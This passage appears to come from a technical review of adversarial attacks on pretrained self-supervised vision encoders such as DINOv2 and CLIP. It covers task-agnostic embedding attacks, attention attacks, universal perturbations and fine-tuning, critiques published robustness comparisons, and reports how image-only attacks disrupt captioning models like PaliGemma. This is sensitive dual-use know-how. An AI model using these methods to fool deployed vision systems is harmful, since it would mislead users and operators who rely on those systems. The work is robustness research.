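A transfer rate is specific to an attack and a pair of models, and the models in published pairs differ in several ways. DINOv2 and Swin, for example, differ in architecture, number of training images and training method. Even two plain vision transformers may use different patch sizes, since DINOv2 divides the image into patches 14 pixels wide and most others use 16.

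The attacker computes the perturbation for one image size, but the target may resize the image first. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which can erase a fine pattern. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping the image weakens their attacks, so a test in which both models take the same input may overstate how well the attacks would work against an unknown system.

Perturbation budgets differ in size and in how they are measured. Rando and colleagues let each value change by up to about 7.7 brightness levels, Musso and colleagues by up to 8, and Wu and colleagues by up to 10. Pulfer and colleagues instead fixed the average squared change, which gave a typical change of 6.4 levels in the iBOT experiment and about 2.6 in most of their other tests. They found little transfer at the lower setting and suggest that larger distortions and better attacks could improve it greatly.

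Papers also count success differently, so the same success rate can mean different things. Rando and colleagues report accuracy after the attack on all images, including those the model already got wrong. Musso and colleagues count only images that the detector had classified correctly, and their detectors have two possible answers, so any error is the one the attacker wanted. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count every change of label, even from one wrong answer to another.

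Which surrogate works best can depend on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong label. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested transfer against commercial image-recognition services. In object classification, pretrained surrogates caused fewer errors than surrogates trained from scratch, but they were better at making the service return a specific wrong label. The study also found that more accurate services weren't necessarily harder to attack, and that no service was the most robust against every kind of attack.

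## Attacking an encoder without knowing its task

An attacker who has downloaded the public encoder behind a company's product may not know whether the company uses it to sort photographs, outline tumours or search an archive. Without labels or a task loss, she can still alter an image to move its embedding as far from the original's as the perturbation budget allows. A large enough change in the embedding will probably disrupt whatever task layer the company has built on the encoder.

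### The objective and the random start

Write f(x) for the embedding of image x. The embedding attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

usually with ε = 8/255. The attacker can solve this approximately with PGD.

The attack can't start at the clean image, however. Close to x the encoder is nearly linear, so the embedding changes by about Jδ, where the matrix J holds the derivative of each embedding component with respect to each pixel value. The squared distance is then ‖Jδ‖², and its gradient is

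2JᵀJδ,

which is zero when δ is zero. (Without the square, the distance has no gradient at that point, and software typically returns zero.) PGD would therefore never change the image. Adding a little random noise first gives the attack a slope to climb.

A toy encoder maps a two-pixel image to the single number 3x₁ − x₂. Changing the pixels by (δ₁, δ₂) moves the embedding by a squared distance of (3δ₁ − δ₂)², whose gradient is 2(3δ₁ − δ₂) × (3, −1). If the random start is (+1, +2), the gradient is (6, −2), and with a budget of 8 levels the attack ends at (+8, −8), which raises the embedding by 32. If the random start is (−2, +1), the gradient is (−42, +14), and the attack ends at (−8, +8), which lowers the embedding by 32. Both attacks reach the same squared distance, but if the company's classifier labels an image "cat" whenever the embedding is above some threshold, only the second can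 change the label of a cat picture.

A vision transformer outputs an embedding for each patch and another, from the "class token", for the whole image. The attacker can change either kind of embedding, or both. For a 224 × 224 image, DINOv2 produces 256 patch embeddings. Tasks that need one answer per image often use the class token, while tasks that need an answer for every pixel use the patch embeddings.

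### DINO and DINOv2 on three kinds of task

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024), Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues compared this attack with task attacks, which use the complete system's loss. They chose DINO and DINOv2 because the embeddings of two other self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SimSiam, were too poor for segmentation and depth estimation. They froze each encoder and trained one linear layer per task.

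Both kinds of attack used a random start and 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The embedding attack shifted the class token for classification and the patch embeddings for the other tasks, so it assumed some knowledge of the task. The task attack was ordinary PGD for classification and SegPGD for segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. SegPGD concentrates at first on the pixels that the model still labels correctly, then gradually gives all pixels about equal weight.

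Each cell in the table gives the result without an attack, under the embedding attack and under the task attack. Segmentation scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions of a category overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories. A perfect score is 1. Depth scores are root mean square errors in metres, so higher is worse.

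| Test | DINOv2 ViT-B | DINO ViT-B | Hardened DINO ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 98% / 4% / 0% | 94% / 1% / 0% | 91% / 73% / 2% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 86% / 0% / 0% | 76% / 0% / 0% | 72% / 55% / 3% |
| STL10, accuracy | 99% / 20% / 0% | 98% / 0% / 0% | 97% / 83% / 23% |
| ADE20k, mIoU | 0.45 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 0.68 / 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.45 / 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.36 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
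| PASCAL VOC, mIoU | 0.83 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.56 / 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.51 / 0.30 / 0.02 |
| NYU-Depth v2, error | 0.46 / 1.29 / 2.74 | 0.61 / 1.28 / 1.79 | 0.68 / 0.92 / 1.71 |

The embedding attack reduced performance on classification and segmentation nearly as much as the task attack did for the two standard encoders. It lowered the DINOv2 classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. A smaller DINOv2 encoder, ViT-S, did no better under the attack.

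The exception was depth estimation, where the embedding attack raised DINOv2 ViT-B's error by 0.83 metres and the task attack raised it by 2.28 metres. This is probably because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, while a depth error can be small or large. Scrambling the embedding is enough to make the depth estimates wrong, but to maximize the error, the attacker has to know the layer that computes them.

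### Why a hardened encoder passes one test and fails the other

The last column shows a DINO encoder that Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned to keep its embeddings stable under perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the classifier built on this encoder kept 73% accuracy under the embedding attack but only 2% under the task attack, with the same budget and number of steps.

The two attacks can disagree this much because they want different things from the embedding. For a linear probe, the lead of the correct category y over a wrong category k is

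(w_y − w_k)·h + (b_y − b_k),

where h is the embedding, w_y and w_k are the probe's weights for the two categories, and b_y and b_k are its constants. If an attack shifts the embedding by Δ, the lead changes by (w_y − w_k)·Δ. The embedding attack makes Δ as long as possible in any direction. The task attack needs Δ to point away from the correct category, and it may be quite short.

In a space of 768 dimensions, the direction of a shift matters a great deal. Suppose the correct category leads by 2 and the vector w_y − w_k has length 1. A shift of length 2 directly opposite to that vector erases the lead. A random shift typically has only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its length along the vector, so it would have to be about 55 long to erase the lead, and half the time it would increase the lead instead. The directions an embedding attack finds aren't really random, but its objective doesn't steer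 them towards a wrong answer.

An attacker can move an ordinary encoder's embedding so far that the direction hardly matters. Hardening probably limits the shift enough that an arbitrary direction no longer works, but a short shift in the right direction still does. The hardened encoder was also trained on perturbations computed to move the embedding, the same kind of attack it then resisted. Kowalczuk and colleagues don't report how far each attack moved the embeddings, which would be the most direct check of this explanation.

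Kowalczuk and colleagues trained the hardened encoder at a budget of 4/255 but tested it at 8/255. This may have lowered its results, but it can't explain the gap between the attacks, since both used 8/255. The best result against a task attack was 23%, on STL10. They point out that STL10's images come from ImageNet, which they also used for hardening, and suspect that the defence works only on data similar to its training images.

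### One perturbation for several tasks

A company may run several systems on one encoder, and an attacker may want a single altered image to disrupt them all. Pulfer and colleagues tested such an attack with a slightly different objective, minimising the cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings. They first subtract the encoder's average embedding from both, because some encoders place all their embeddings far from the origin in roughly the same direction, which gives even unrelated images a high cosine similarity. Centring strengthened the attack slightly on all four encoders they tested. It lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for MAE and from 5.6% to 5.4% for DINO.

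Cosine similarity is at its maximum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero. But Pulfer and colleagues' published algorithm starts at the clean image, so their code presumably relies on rounding errors or adds some noise. The algorithm takes 50 steps within a limit of 8/255, and the typical change in these tests was about 2.6 brightness levels.

The table shows their results for a frozen DINOv2 ViT-B with one layer trained for classification and another for segmentation, both on PASCAL VOC.

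| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 80.8% |
| Embedding attack on the class token | 11.8% | 23.5% |
| Embedding attack on the patches | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Embedding attack on both | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| Task attack on classification | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Task attack on segmentation | 43.9% | 8.9% |

Attacking the patch embeddings worked best, even against classification. On the smaller ViT-S, the patch attack reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, while the class-token attack reduced it to 7.5%. The patch attack did more damage even though it moved the class token less (a cosine similarity of −0.3 instead of −0.8). The classifier may have used the patch embeddings as well as the class token. If it used only the class token, this is another case where the larger shift did less damage.

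Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks aimed at one task do more harm to that task and less to others. Their results support this for the segmentation attack, which left 43.9% of images correctly classified, but not for the classification attack, which damaged segmentation more than the class-token attack did. The patch attack damaged segmentation more than the segmentation attack did, so the segmentation attack was not the strongest possible.

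The same method disrupted systems with much more than a linear layer on top of the encoder. In a medium-difficulty search task on photographs of Oxford buildings, DINOv2 ViT-B's mean average precision (a measure of how highly the correct matches rank) fell from 71.7% to 2.0%. The largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G, fell from 72.9% to 7.5%. CLIP's accuracy at choosing among ImageNet's category names fell from 56% to 0.03%.

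PaliGemma combines a SigLIP image encoder with a language model that writes captions and answers questions. The attack used only the image encoder, which is much smaller than the language model and so takes less compute to attack. PaliGemma's score on CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people, fell from 131 to 16. For example, the model described a picture of three dogs sniffing near a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse on a table. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 96% to 76%, but a model can often guess those answers without the picture.

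### Attacking where the encoder looks

An attacker can also interfere with an earlier stage of the computation. In each attention layer, a transformer calculates a matrix A whose entries set how much each patch takes from every other patch. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attack the last of these matrices by minimising

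Σ A(x)ᵣ꜀ · A(x + δ)ᵣ꜀,

summed over all pairs of patches r and c and over the layer's parallel attention "heads", with a constant factor for the number of patches. The sum is large when the altered image puts its attention in the same places as the original. A softmax makes each row of the matrix sum to one, so attention that leaves one patch must go to others. The attack therefore shifts attention from patches that mattered to patches that didn't.

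The full method adds a term for the distance between the embeddings. This term is printed with the wrong sign, which would keep the embedding in place, but the text makes clear that the aim is to push it away. The attack runs for 250 steps with Adam, an optimiser more often used to train networks.

With a budget of only 2/255, the combined attack caused a ViT-B classifier to misclassify 98.4% of images, compared with 99.9% for PGD, which had the labels. Attacking the embedding alone reached 97.9% and attacking attention alone reached 86.4%, so attention added very little to classification attacks. Attention helped more against captioning models. At 8/255, the attention attack lowered the CIDEr score of BLIP-2, another captioning model, from 129 to 8, while the embedding attack lowered it to 19.

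Silva and colleagues argue that attention matters most for tasks that depend on spatial detail, and they also report an advantage for their attention attack against DINOv2 on depth and segmentation. This part of their argument is weaker, because most of the reported advantage seems to come from comparison with a weak embedding attack. Their results without an attack and under the depth task attack are identical to those of Kowalczuk and colleagues, so the two groups appear to have tested the same models at the same budget. For ViT-B, the attention attack raised the depth error to 1.35 metres, compared with 1.07 for their own embedding attack and 1.29 for Kowalczuk's earlier one. For ViT-S, Kowalczuk's embedding attack was slightly better than the attention attack, at 1.54 against 1.50.

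### Universal perturbations for pretrained encoders

An attacker who wants to prepare a perturbation in advance needs a universal one, and she must compute it without knowing which images the company will process.

*Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) introduces universal perturbations designed to keep working after a developer fine-tunes the encoder. The method, L4A, raises activations in the encoder's early layers, which hold simple features such as edges and textures and usually change less than later layers during fine-tuning. Ban and Dong also add random noise while computing the perturbation so that it depends less on particular images. They report much higher success rates than earlier methods on ten tasks.

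*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* introduced a rival method, AdvEncoder, which trains a generator to turn a fixed noise pattern into one perturbation. One part of its loss pushes the embeddings of altered images away from those of the originals. Another encourages changes to the images' high-frequency content, or fine texture, because networks rely heavily on texture and the attacker has no labels to identify which changes matter. A third keeps the perturbation small.

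The average success rate against encoders pretrained on ImageNet, with a budget of 10/255, ranged from 67% to 83% depending on the pretraining method. Each average covers eight combinations of attacker's images and task. The rate against DINO was 73%. These rates are well below those of attacks computed for each image, as expected for a single fixed pattern.

AdvEncoder can also produce a visible patch that covers 3% of the image. Pixels inside the patch can change by any amount, so no L∞ budget applies. The patch's average success rate was 91% to 95%. An attacker could print such a patch and place it in a scene, but the reported rates are for patches added digitally in the bottom right corner.

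One comparison tested attacks on six ImageNet encoders, with STL10 as the task and CIFAR-10 as the source of the attacker's images. AdvEncoder's perturbations succeeded on 53% to 62% of images, while three versions of Ban and Dong's method succeeded on 25% to 54%. Which method works better may depend on how much the attacker knows about the pretraining. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) found that Ban and Dong's method worked best overall when the attacker had full knowledge of it, and that AdvEncoder worked best when the attacker had only partial knowledge.

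### Matching a chosen image

Pushing an embedding away gives the attacker no control over the result. She can get control by choosing a second image x_t and minimising

‖f(x + δ) − f(x_t)‖₂.

If the two embeddings matched exactly, every task layer that uses only the embedding would treat the altered image the same way as x_t. The attacker can therefore make a system treat an image as a horse without knowing whether the system has a category for horses. Moving an embedding a long way in an unspecified direction gives no such guarantee. The targeted attack also needs no random start, since the gradient at the clean image usually isn't zero.

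Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, trained a generator that takes each image and outputs a perturbation to bring its embedding close to that of a chosen "threat image". They tested ten pretraining methods, all with small ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered image the same label as the threat image.

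The average success rate depended on whether the attacker's images resembled those of the task. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the average was 100% on CIFAR-10, 93% on STL10 and 61% on Animals-10, a set of animal photographs. On Animals-10, success rates for individual encoders ranged from 21% to 98%. Training the generator on Animals-10 raised the average there to 98%.

The attack also worked on larger or different encoders, with success rates of 53% to nearly 100% against a DINO vision transformer and 68% to 100% against CLIP. Results varied widely when the target encoder's pretraining method differed from the one used to train the generator. A generator trained on SwAV fooled a SimCLR encoder 93% of the time but fooled a VIbCReg encoder, which uses a decorrelation method, only 4% of the time.

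The attack needed a different perturbation for each image. When Lei and colleagues optimised a single perturbation for all images, average success on CIFAR-10 fell from nearly 100% to 35%, and on Animals-10 to 9%. This makes sense, because the embeddings of different images have to move in different directions to reach the same point.

Lei and colleagues limit the perturbation to some ε but don't state its value, which makes these success rates hard to judge. Their loss also penalizes the size of the perturbation, and when they removed this penalty, the altered images became visibly different from the originals. The limit must therefore have been loose, and the success rates may not hold at 8/255.

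*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) sets up the same kind of attack for CLIP and DINOv3 but limits how many values may change instead of how much each changes. The attack starts from a given canvas and edits a few hundred of its 150,528 values to bring the embedding close enough to a chosen caption, image or category for the edited image to rank among that target's top matches. Such an image can exceed an L∞ limit of 8/255 at every edited pixel and still be almost blank.

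### When the developer fine-tunes the encoder

If a company fine-tunes the public encoder, the attacker's copy no longer matches the deployed one. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that attacks on public encoders still work after fine-tuning and treats this as one of their defining characteristics, but the evidence that they still work is more mixed.

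Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders on ImageNet in two ways and attacked the fine-tuned versions with perturbations computed on the public ones. One of the two ways, LoRA, uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The table gives accuracy under the embedding attack on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

| Encoder | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
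|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full fine-tuning stopped most of these attacks. But when Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders on STL10, their targeted attack still succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on average. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* also reports that AdvEncoder stayed effective against a fully fine-tuned MoCo encoder.

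Lei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning barely changed their encoders' weights. Pulfer's encoders had much more opportunity to change, because ImageNet has over a million training images and STL10 has only 5,000 labelled ones. The size of the perturbations may also matter. The typical change was 2.6 levels in Pulfer's experiment, while AdvEncoder allowed up to 10 and the limit for Lei's attack is unstated. Pulfer also used plain PGD, whose perturbations tend to overfit to the model used to create them. A stronger transfer attack might have done better against the fully fine-tuned encoders, though plain PGD was enough against encoders fine-tuned with LoRA.

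## Whether self-supervised encoders are more robust than supervised ones

White-box attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 leave too little accuracy to compare self-supervised and supervised encoders. They almost completely defeated classifiers built on DINO and DINOv2, and even at a slightly smaller budget, Rando and colleagues' PGD attack left both DINO and a supervised transformer with less than 1% accuracy. A useful comparison therefore requires much smaller perturbations.

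Two studies that did so reached opposite conclusions. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, found contrastive encoders more fragile than supervised ones and proposed a reason. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one and concluded that the self-supervised ones are generally more robust. ("Discriminative" excludes masked reconstruction methods such as MAE.)

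The two groups' measurements agree fairly well for the encoders both attacked. Their conclusions differ mainly because each group also tested encoders the other did not, and because Çağatan and colleagues averaged over many attacks of very different strength.

### Why contrastive training might make an encoder fragile

For an image x, a second view x⁺ of the same image and N other images xᵢ⁻, the contrastive loss is

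L = −ln [ sim(x, x⁺) / (sim(x, x⁺) + Σ sim(x, xᵢ⁻)) ],  with  sim(x, y) = exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ).

The constant τ sets how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. Every embedding f(x) has length 1, so the embeddings lie on a hypersphere, the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. The loss falls when the embeddings of the two views of x move closer together and when those of other images move away from x's.

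Contrastive training without labels pushes the representations of two cat pictures apart, just as it does those of a cat and a truck. The two cats are a false negative because the loss treats them as different even though they belong to the same category. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common categories, about one in ten of the other images in a batch is a false negative for any given image.

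Gupta and colleagues argue that these pairs cause the fragility. If every image repels every other, the images end up spread evenly over the hypersphere. Each category then covers a wide region that touches its neighbours, and many images lie close to a boundary. Supervised training doesn't push images of the same category apart, so it can gather them into tight, widely separated clusters.

A circle can stand in for the hypersphere. Suppose an encoder places images of six cats and six dogs evenly spaced around it, with the cats on one half and the dogs on the other. Neighbours are 30° apart, and four of the twelve images are only 15° from a boundary. If the encoder instead gathers the cats at one point and the dogs at the opposite point, every image is 90° from a boundary. An attack that can rotate any embedding by 20° can change four labels in the first arrangement and none in the second.

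The argument's weak point is the example's assumption that the attack can rotate both encoders' embeddings equally far. Robustness depends on how far an embedding is from the boundary and how far a small change in the pixels can move it. Gupta and colleagues' geometry covers only the distance to the boundary. They add that deep classifiers are typically smooth, but this doesn't show that both kinds of encoder are equally smooth. In SimCLR, the loss acts on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which developers normally discard before they train a linear probe. The embeddings the probe receives may therefore not be spread as evenly as the projection head's outputs.

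### A controlled test on small images

To isolate the effect of the training method, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The first used labels and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second used labels and a contrastive loss that pulls together all images of a category and pushes apart only images of different categories. The third, SimCLR, used no labels. Each network trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the training images) with nearly the same random crops and colour changes, and the results are averages over five runs.

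They also tried to remove the false negatives. During training, their filter drops an image from the negatives if its embedding is too similar to that of x. The threshold starts at a cosine similarity of 0.99 and falls to 0.7 as the embeddings become more reliable. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
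| Labels, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Labels, contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| SimCLR with the filter | 93.5% | 33.6% | 24.9% | 19.3% |

SimCLR did worst under every attack. Its categories were also less well separated. The average distance between images of different categories was 1.19 times the average distance between images of the same category, compared with 1.98 times for the supervised contrastive network.

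The filter is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, since it changes only which pairs the loss pushes apart. Gupta and colleagues measure the gap by relative loss, the share of a network's clean accuracy that an attack removes. FGSM at 8/255 removed 71% of SimCLR's accuracy and 59% of the supervised contrastive network's. With the filter, SimCLR lost 64%, closing 7 points of the 12-point gap, or 58%. Depending on the attack, the filter closed between 58% and 72% of the gap. The filtered SimCLR was also slightly more robust than the ordinary cross-entropy network under all three attacks in the table, though it was trained without labels. False negatives may therefore make an encoder fragile, and it may be possible to avoid this without labels.

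The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret. With 100 categories, only about one pair in a hundred is a false negative, so SimCLR's disadvantage should shrink. Under AutoAttack, the gap in relative loss between SimCLR and the supervised contrastive network shrank from about 11 points to 3, but the gap between SimCLR and the cross-entropy network stayed at about 5. SimCLR was still the least robust of the three under every attack.

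Contrastive encoders for video showed a larger disadvantage. On UCF101, a dataset of human action clips, an encoder called TCLR had 75.5% clean accuracy and the supervised network had 59.4%. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TCLR's accuracy fell to 4.0% and the supervised network's to 12.6%.

All these differences appear under weak attacks or small perturbations. Under multi-step PGD at 8/255, SimCLR and the supervised network both had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

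### Published ImageNet encoders

Gupta and colleagues then ran 40-step PGD attacks on encoders that other groups had trained on ImageNet. The budgets are given here in brightness levels because they are so small.

| Encoder | No attack | PGD, 0.25 levels | AutoAttack, 0.25 levels | PGD, 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.7% | 28.2% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 74.6% | 32.6% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
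| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 69.0% | 10.9% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 75.3% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 81.1% | 59.6% | 47.0% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B, DINO | 78.0% | 58.0% | 51.5% | 14.1% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 39.9% | 27.9% | 2.4% |

The contrastive encoders, SimCLR and MoCo v3, were clearly less robust than the supervised network of the same architecture. So was SwAV, which has no negative pairs but forces images to spread evenly over its clusters. BYOL and DINO use neither negative pairs nor forced spreading and did much better, and BYOL was more robust than the supervised ResNet-50 in every column. This pattern fits the explanation well. It also means the study did not show that self-supervised encoders as a group are more fragile, and the claim in its title covers only contrastive ones.

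Saving the altered image would round away the smaller budget's quarter-level changes, because image files normally store whole brightness levels. An attacker who can submit only such a file can't use these perturbations. The smallest change she can make is one level, and at that budget every ResNet-50 in the table has less than 2% accuracy. For ResNets, the comparison therefore gives some information about how sensitive the encoders are but very little about their safety in use.

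The transformers still differ at a budget of one level, where the supervised ViT-B kept almost twice as much accuracy as DINO and eleven times as much as MoCo v3. But DINO did better than the supervised ViT-B under AutoAttack at a quarter of a level, so the order depends on the attack and the budget. These published checkpoints also differ in training recipe and in accuracy without an attack, so the supervised transformer's advantage may come from its recipe rather than its labels.

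### Seven self-supervised ResNets and one supervised

Çağatan and colleagues used more encoders and attacks. All eight encoders were ResNet-50 networks with 23.5 million weights in the backbone, pretrained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. The supervised one came from the PyTorch software library. The group ran 18 per-image attacks and 16 universal ones on ImageNet.

They list L∞ budgets of 0.25 and 1 without a unit, which is almost certainly one brightness level, or 1/255. Under FGSM at these budgets, they report accuracies of 58.36% and 22.17% for DINO's ViT-B and 46.69% and 13.21% for MoCo v3's. Gupta and colleagues report the same four figures at 0.25/255 and 1/255.

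The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD and the average relative loss over each group of attacks.

| ResNet-50 | No attack | PGD, 0.25 levels | PGD, 1 level | Loss, per-image attacks | Loss, universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 42.6% | 0.8% | 54% | 36% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 39.8% | 0.5% | 56% | 39% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 42.6% | 1.2% | 54% | 42% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 42.6% | 1.2% | 54% | 43% |
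| Supervised | 76.1% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 59% | 50% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.8% | 0.2% | 61% | 44% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 63% | 50% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 25.9% | 0.1% | 64% | 44% |

Under per-image attacks, four self-supervised encoders lost less accuracy than the supervised network, and SimCLR, SwAV and DINO lost more. Averaged over all 34 attacks, SwAV still lost more than the supervised network (57% compared with 55%), and DINO lost the same amount. The paper's claim that self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust on ImageNet is therefore too strong.

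Both studies tested three of the same self-supervised ResNets: BYOL, SimCLR and SwAV. In both, BYOL was more robust than the supervised network under PGD at a quarter of a level, and SimCLR and SwAV were less robust. The studies conflict on contrastive learning mainly because of MoCo v3. Gupta and colleagues tested it only as a transformer, which was weak, while Çağatan and colleagues also tested it as a ResNet-50, which was the most robust of all the encoders they tested.

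That last result counts against the false-negative explanation, because MoCo v3 pushes images of the same category apart just as SimCLR does. DINO uses no negative pairs, yet its ResNet-50 was among the least robust. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances within and between categories for CIFAR-10 and found that they had no meaningful relation to robustness. False negatives probably do some harm, as the filter experiment suggests, but they can't explain how the encoders rank in the table.

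### How much the averages hide

The average over per-image attacks gives weak and strong attacks equal weight. One of the 18 attacks changes a single pixel and left the supervised network with 73.3% accuracy, almost what it had without an attack. Another, EADEN, reduced every network's accuracy to 0%. Five attacks that each left the supervised network above 60% account for about three fifths of its average score. A model can therefore raise its average by doing slightly better against weak attacks, even though an attacker would choose a strong one.

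PGD at one level is a better guide, and the eight networks' accuracy under it ranges from 0.1% to 1.2%. The differences are large under PGD at a quarter of a level, but the attack seems to have run badly. For six of the eight networks, 40 steps of PGD left more accuracy than a single FGSM step, which Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom of an unsound evaluation. Too large a step could explain this, since each step would move the pixels from one edge of the tiny budget to the other, but the settings don't include the step size.

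Gupta and colleagues ran PGD with the same budget and number of steps, and it reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 10.9% instead of 26.8%, and SwAV's to 11.7% instead of 26.7%. The supervised network's accuracy fell less, from 35.4% to 28.2%, so the better attack widened its lead over both.

The ImageNet accuracies of Barlow Twins and VICReg differ by at most 0.05 points on 16 of the 18 per-image attacks, and their clean accuracies on two of the smaller datasets are identical to two decimal places. Separately trained networks rarely agree so closely, even when their objectives are this similar. The group may have loaded the same weights for both, in which case it tested six self-supervised encoders rather than seven.

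The advantage against universal perturbations is more general. The supervised network and SwAV lost half their accuracy on average, and the other six lost 36% to 44%. These averages also cover very different attacks. Under SSP, which distorts a network's internal features, the supervised network kept 9% and MoCo v3 kept 49%. Under FG-UAP, the strongest universal attack in the set, no network kept more than 4.3%. The listed budgets cover only FGSM and PGD, so it isn't clear how large the universal perturbations were.

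### What in the pretraining makes a difference

Çağatan and colleagues compared MoCo's three versions to see which changes had made it more robust. Averaged over all attacks, version 1 lost 71% of its accuracy, version 2 lost 52% and version 3 lost 46%. The improvement from version 1 to version 2 was mostly against universal attacks, where the loss fell from 77% to 39%. The improvement from version 2 to version 3 was mostly against per-image attacks, where the loss fell from 64% to 54%.

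Version 2 added a projection head with several layers and stronger augmentation (larger random changes to the training views). Version 3 removed the queue of stored negatives, added another small network called a prediction head, and used larger batches. Çağatan and colleagues credit the two heads with most of the gains. This is plausible, but each version changed several things at once, and no experiment isolates their effects.

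They also suggest that momentum, the use of a second, slowly averaged encoder like DINO's teacher, improves robustness. But in their own results, MoCo version 1, which already used such an encoder, was the least robust of the three, and DINO's ResNet-50 also did badly.

Augmentation may matter more than Çağatan and colleagues allow. They tested versions of BYOL that differed in the random changes applied to the training views. Under 40-step PGD at a quarter of a level, the version without colour distortion kept 25.8% accuracy, the version with only cropping and colour changes kept 30.9%, and standard BYOL kept 39.8%. Some of this gap comes from the reduced versions' lower clean accuracy. Even so, standard BYOL led the version without colour distortion by 14 points, while the most robust self-supervised encoder led the supervised network by only 7. The result of any comparison that doesn't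 match the augmentations could therefore be due to them instead of the use of labels.

Batch size had a smaller effect. With batches of 128 and 512 images, BYOL kept 35.5% and 37.7% under the same attack.

Longer training made SwAV and MoCo v3 more robust at the small budget. Under PGD at a quarter of a level, SwAV's accuracy rose from 19.1% with 100 epochs of training to 26.7% with 800, and MoCo v3's rose from 38.1% with 100 epochs to 42.6% with 1,000. At one level, accuracy fell slightly for both, but it was below 2% at both training lengths. Since self-supervised encoders usually train for longer than supervised ones, some of their advantage at the small budget may come from the extra epochs.

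None of these factors was the same for all eight encoders. The group used the best published checkpoint for each method, which is sensible for someone choosing an encoder to download but doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the checkpoints differ in augmentation, batch size, number of epochs and additional network heads. The group also used only one checkpoint per method, so it couldn't measure how much robustness varies between training runs. Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR experiment is much better controlled but includes only one self-supervised method, SimCLR.

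### ResNets and vision transformers

Which of two pretraining methods is more robust can depend on the architecture. Among Çağatan and colleagues' ResNet-50s, MoCo v3 kept 42.6% under 40-step PGD at a quarter of a level, and DINO kept 25.9%. DINO did better than MoCo v3 with vision transformers. With small ones, about the same size as a ResNet-50, DINO kept 51.0% and MoCo v3 kept 33.5%. With ViT-B, which has about four times as many weights, DINO kept 57.9% and MoCo v3 kept 45.1%.

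Some of the other transformer results look unreliable. The group had to adapt several universal attacks designed for convolutional networks. One of them reduced all four transformers to exactly 0.10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories, but lowered each ResNet's accuracy by less than ten points. Another barely affected the transformers. In the per-image results, 20 steps of PGD at one level reduced the small DINO transformer to 0.00%, but 40 steps left it with 3.84%. The average accuracy losses for transformers include these results, so they are a poor basis for comparison.

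Çağatan and colleagues didn't test a supervised transformer, but Gupta and colleagues did, and it was more robust than MoCo v3 under every attack and more robust than DINO under every attack except AutoAttack. They decline to conclude that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, citing earlier work that traces such differences to training. The same caution applies to crediting labels for the supervised transformer's lead. Among newer encoders, Musso and colleagues' attack was less successful against DINOv2 than against the supervised Swin, but it was probably too weak to show which is more robust. Neither Gupta's nor Çağatan's comparison includes MAE or DINOv3.

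### Linear probes and fine-tuning

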